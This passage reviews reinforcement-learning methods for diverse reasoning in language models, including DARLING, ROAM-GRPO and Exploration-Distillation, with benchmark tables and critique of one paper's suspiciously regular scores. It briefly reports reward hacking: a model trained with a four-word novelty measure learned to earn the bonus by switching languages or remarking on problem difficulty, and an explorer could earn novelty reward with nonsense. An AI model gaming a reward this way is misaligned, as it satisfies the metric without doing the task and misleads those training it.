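Sinha and colleagues tested FlowRL and their own method on HypoSpace, a benchmark for which a program can list every valid hypothesis. The tasks are to find causal graphs that fit experimental results, block structures that match a view from above, and logical formulas that fit observations. They trained Gemma-3 4B on 39 to 50 examples per task and measured the share of valid hypotheses that it found on new examples:

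| | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, and because the lists are complete, nobody has to judge what counts as different. But the method seems sensitive to its settings. With ε = 0.2, recovery on causal graphs was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method.

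FlowRL did no better than GRPO overall, but this is weak evidence against it because the tasks were small and the researchers were comparing it with their own competing method. Any target distribution also depends on what counts as one outcome. If each correct text counts as a separate outcome, a solution method that can be worded in more ways gets more probability, as with UCPO.

### Asking another model whether two methods differ

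*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to compare the reasoning itself. In its method, DARLING, this model is a classifier that decides whether two solutions are equivalent. DARLING then multiplies each solution's reward by the share of the other rollouts that differ from it. Wrong solutions still get no reward, however unusual they are.

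If the classifier groups the five algebra solutions together and treats the other three as different, each algebra solution earns 3/7 and the diagram solution earns 1. DARLING subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.04 for each algebra solution, 0.61 for the diagram solution and −0.39 for each wrong solution. The diagram solution's advantage is now more than three times the combined advantage of the algebra solutions.

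Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 maths problems and tested them on four competition benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised average pass@1 by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. It raised pass@128 by 7.6 and 10.2 points. A reward for variety therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on the first attempt.

The choice of measure matters. Replacing the classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other rollout lowered the 4B model's pass@1 to 22.5%, below GRPO's 23.4%. The model had learned to collect the bonus by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

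A classifier is harder to exploit than a word count, but a model could still learn its weaknesses. DARLING's maths classifier was trained on judgements from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it may repeat that model's mistakes. The higher pass@128 suggests that any such mistakes did little harm here.

Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, use a larger model as a judge to choose training examples. Once the model being trained solves a problem reliably, they show it one of its own solutions and ask for one that uses a different method. The judge checks whether the reasoning is sound and how much the method differs. They then use supervised training on the sound solution whose method differs most, along with one of the model's ordinary solutions so that it doesn't forget the usual method.

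After 6,000 steps of training on 1,000 difficult MATH problems with the new method, Qwen3.5-2B reached a pass@1 of only 55.5% on new MATH problems, against 69.7% with GRPO. Pass@16 was about the same for both. Starting the new method only after 5,000 steps of GRPO gave the best pass@16 on Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark, with a peak of 46.0% against 41.3% for GRPO. That difference is 19 problems out of 400 and is between each run's best checkpoint. The score also fluctuated after the peak.

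Duan and Thomson also had Claude Opus 5.5 sort the final models' solutions by method. Models trained with their approach found 0.25 more distinct correct methods per problem than those trained with GRPO on MATH, and 0.10 more on Omni-MATH. The differences rose to 0.84 and 0.65 when wrong solutions were counted too, so much of the added variety was in wrong solutions.

### Exploring with one model and training another

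In *Exploration-Distillation*, Punjwani and Goldblum use a separate explorer and student so that the final model isn't trained with the novelty bonus. They argue that the bonus can damage knowledge that a maths reward doesn't test, and that training can't repair this damage because it doesn't affect the reward.

One round works as follows:

1. The explorer trains with DAPO and a reward of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, plus λ times a novelty score if the solution is correct. A penalty discourages overlong solutions.
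2. A filter removes solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive. It keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The student, which starts from the same base model, learns from these solutions by supervised training. It then trains with DAPO and no novelty bonus.

The novelty score comes from two small networks that take the explorer's internal activations as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to predict the first network's output on the solutions produced so far. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar solutions, so it serves as the score. Giving the bonus to wrong solutions as well made training unstable, because the explorer could earn it by writing unfamiliar nonsense.

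With a budget of 300 updates, the explorer gets 200 and the student 100. The full version splits the same budget across several rounds, each starting from the previous round's student, and can run several explorers in parallel. In a four-round schedule, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The table shows average pass@1 followed by average pass@64 over five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| | Before training | DAPO | One round | Several rounds |
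|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 / 73.8 | 45.6 / 74.6 | 48.9 / 77.8 | 51.8 / 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 / 79.9 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 66.5 / 87.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0 / 56.5 | 29.6 / 60.1 | 32.2 / 64.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

On these figures, separating the two roles improves both accuracy and coverage. The filter and the student's reinforcement learning both seem necessary. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.1% and the full single-round procedure scored 52.8%, but leaving out either the filter or the student's reinforcement learning lowered the procedure's score to 49.8%.

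Because the filter keeps one solution per problem, the student doesn't train on two methods for the same problem in any one round, but it can still learn different methods from different problems. On AIME 2024, the student's solutions showed more distinct approaches than a DAPO model's, scoring 0.143 against 0.096 with the classifier from Li and colleagues, though these scores include wrong solutions.

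Making the explorer's answers more novel helped only up to a point. With λ = 2, the 1.7B explorer gave an average of 23.6 different answers to each AIME problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the base model's 8.9. Accuracy was highest when λ was about 0.5.

Two of the paper's comparisons can't count as evidence until Punjwani and Goldblum explain their scores. One is a DAPO run with four times as many steps, meant to show that longer training doesn't catch up with the new method. For all three models and all seven values of k, its score is the midpoint between ordinary DAPO and one round of the new method, to within 0.01 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 is 45.63% with DAPO, 48.93% with one round and 47.28% with the longer run. The other comparison adds the novelty bonus directly to DAPO. In all 21 cases, its score lies three-quarters of the way from the base model to DAPO, again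 to within 0.01 points. Separate training runs would not produce such exact patterns, and without an explanation, the other figures in the same table call for caution too.

This weakens the case for using a separate explorer, because the second comparison directly tested whether a novelty bonus harms maths performance in the model that receives it. Punjwani and Goldblum also report that the direct bonus pushed scores on general knowledge and instruction-following tests slightly below the base model's. But DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@128 with its bonus applied directly, so a separate explorer isn't always necessary. Training the explorer with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged would show how much of the gain comes from novelty and how much from learning from filtered solutions.
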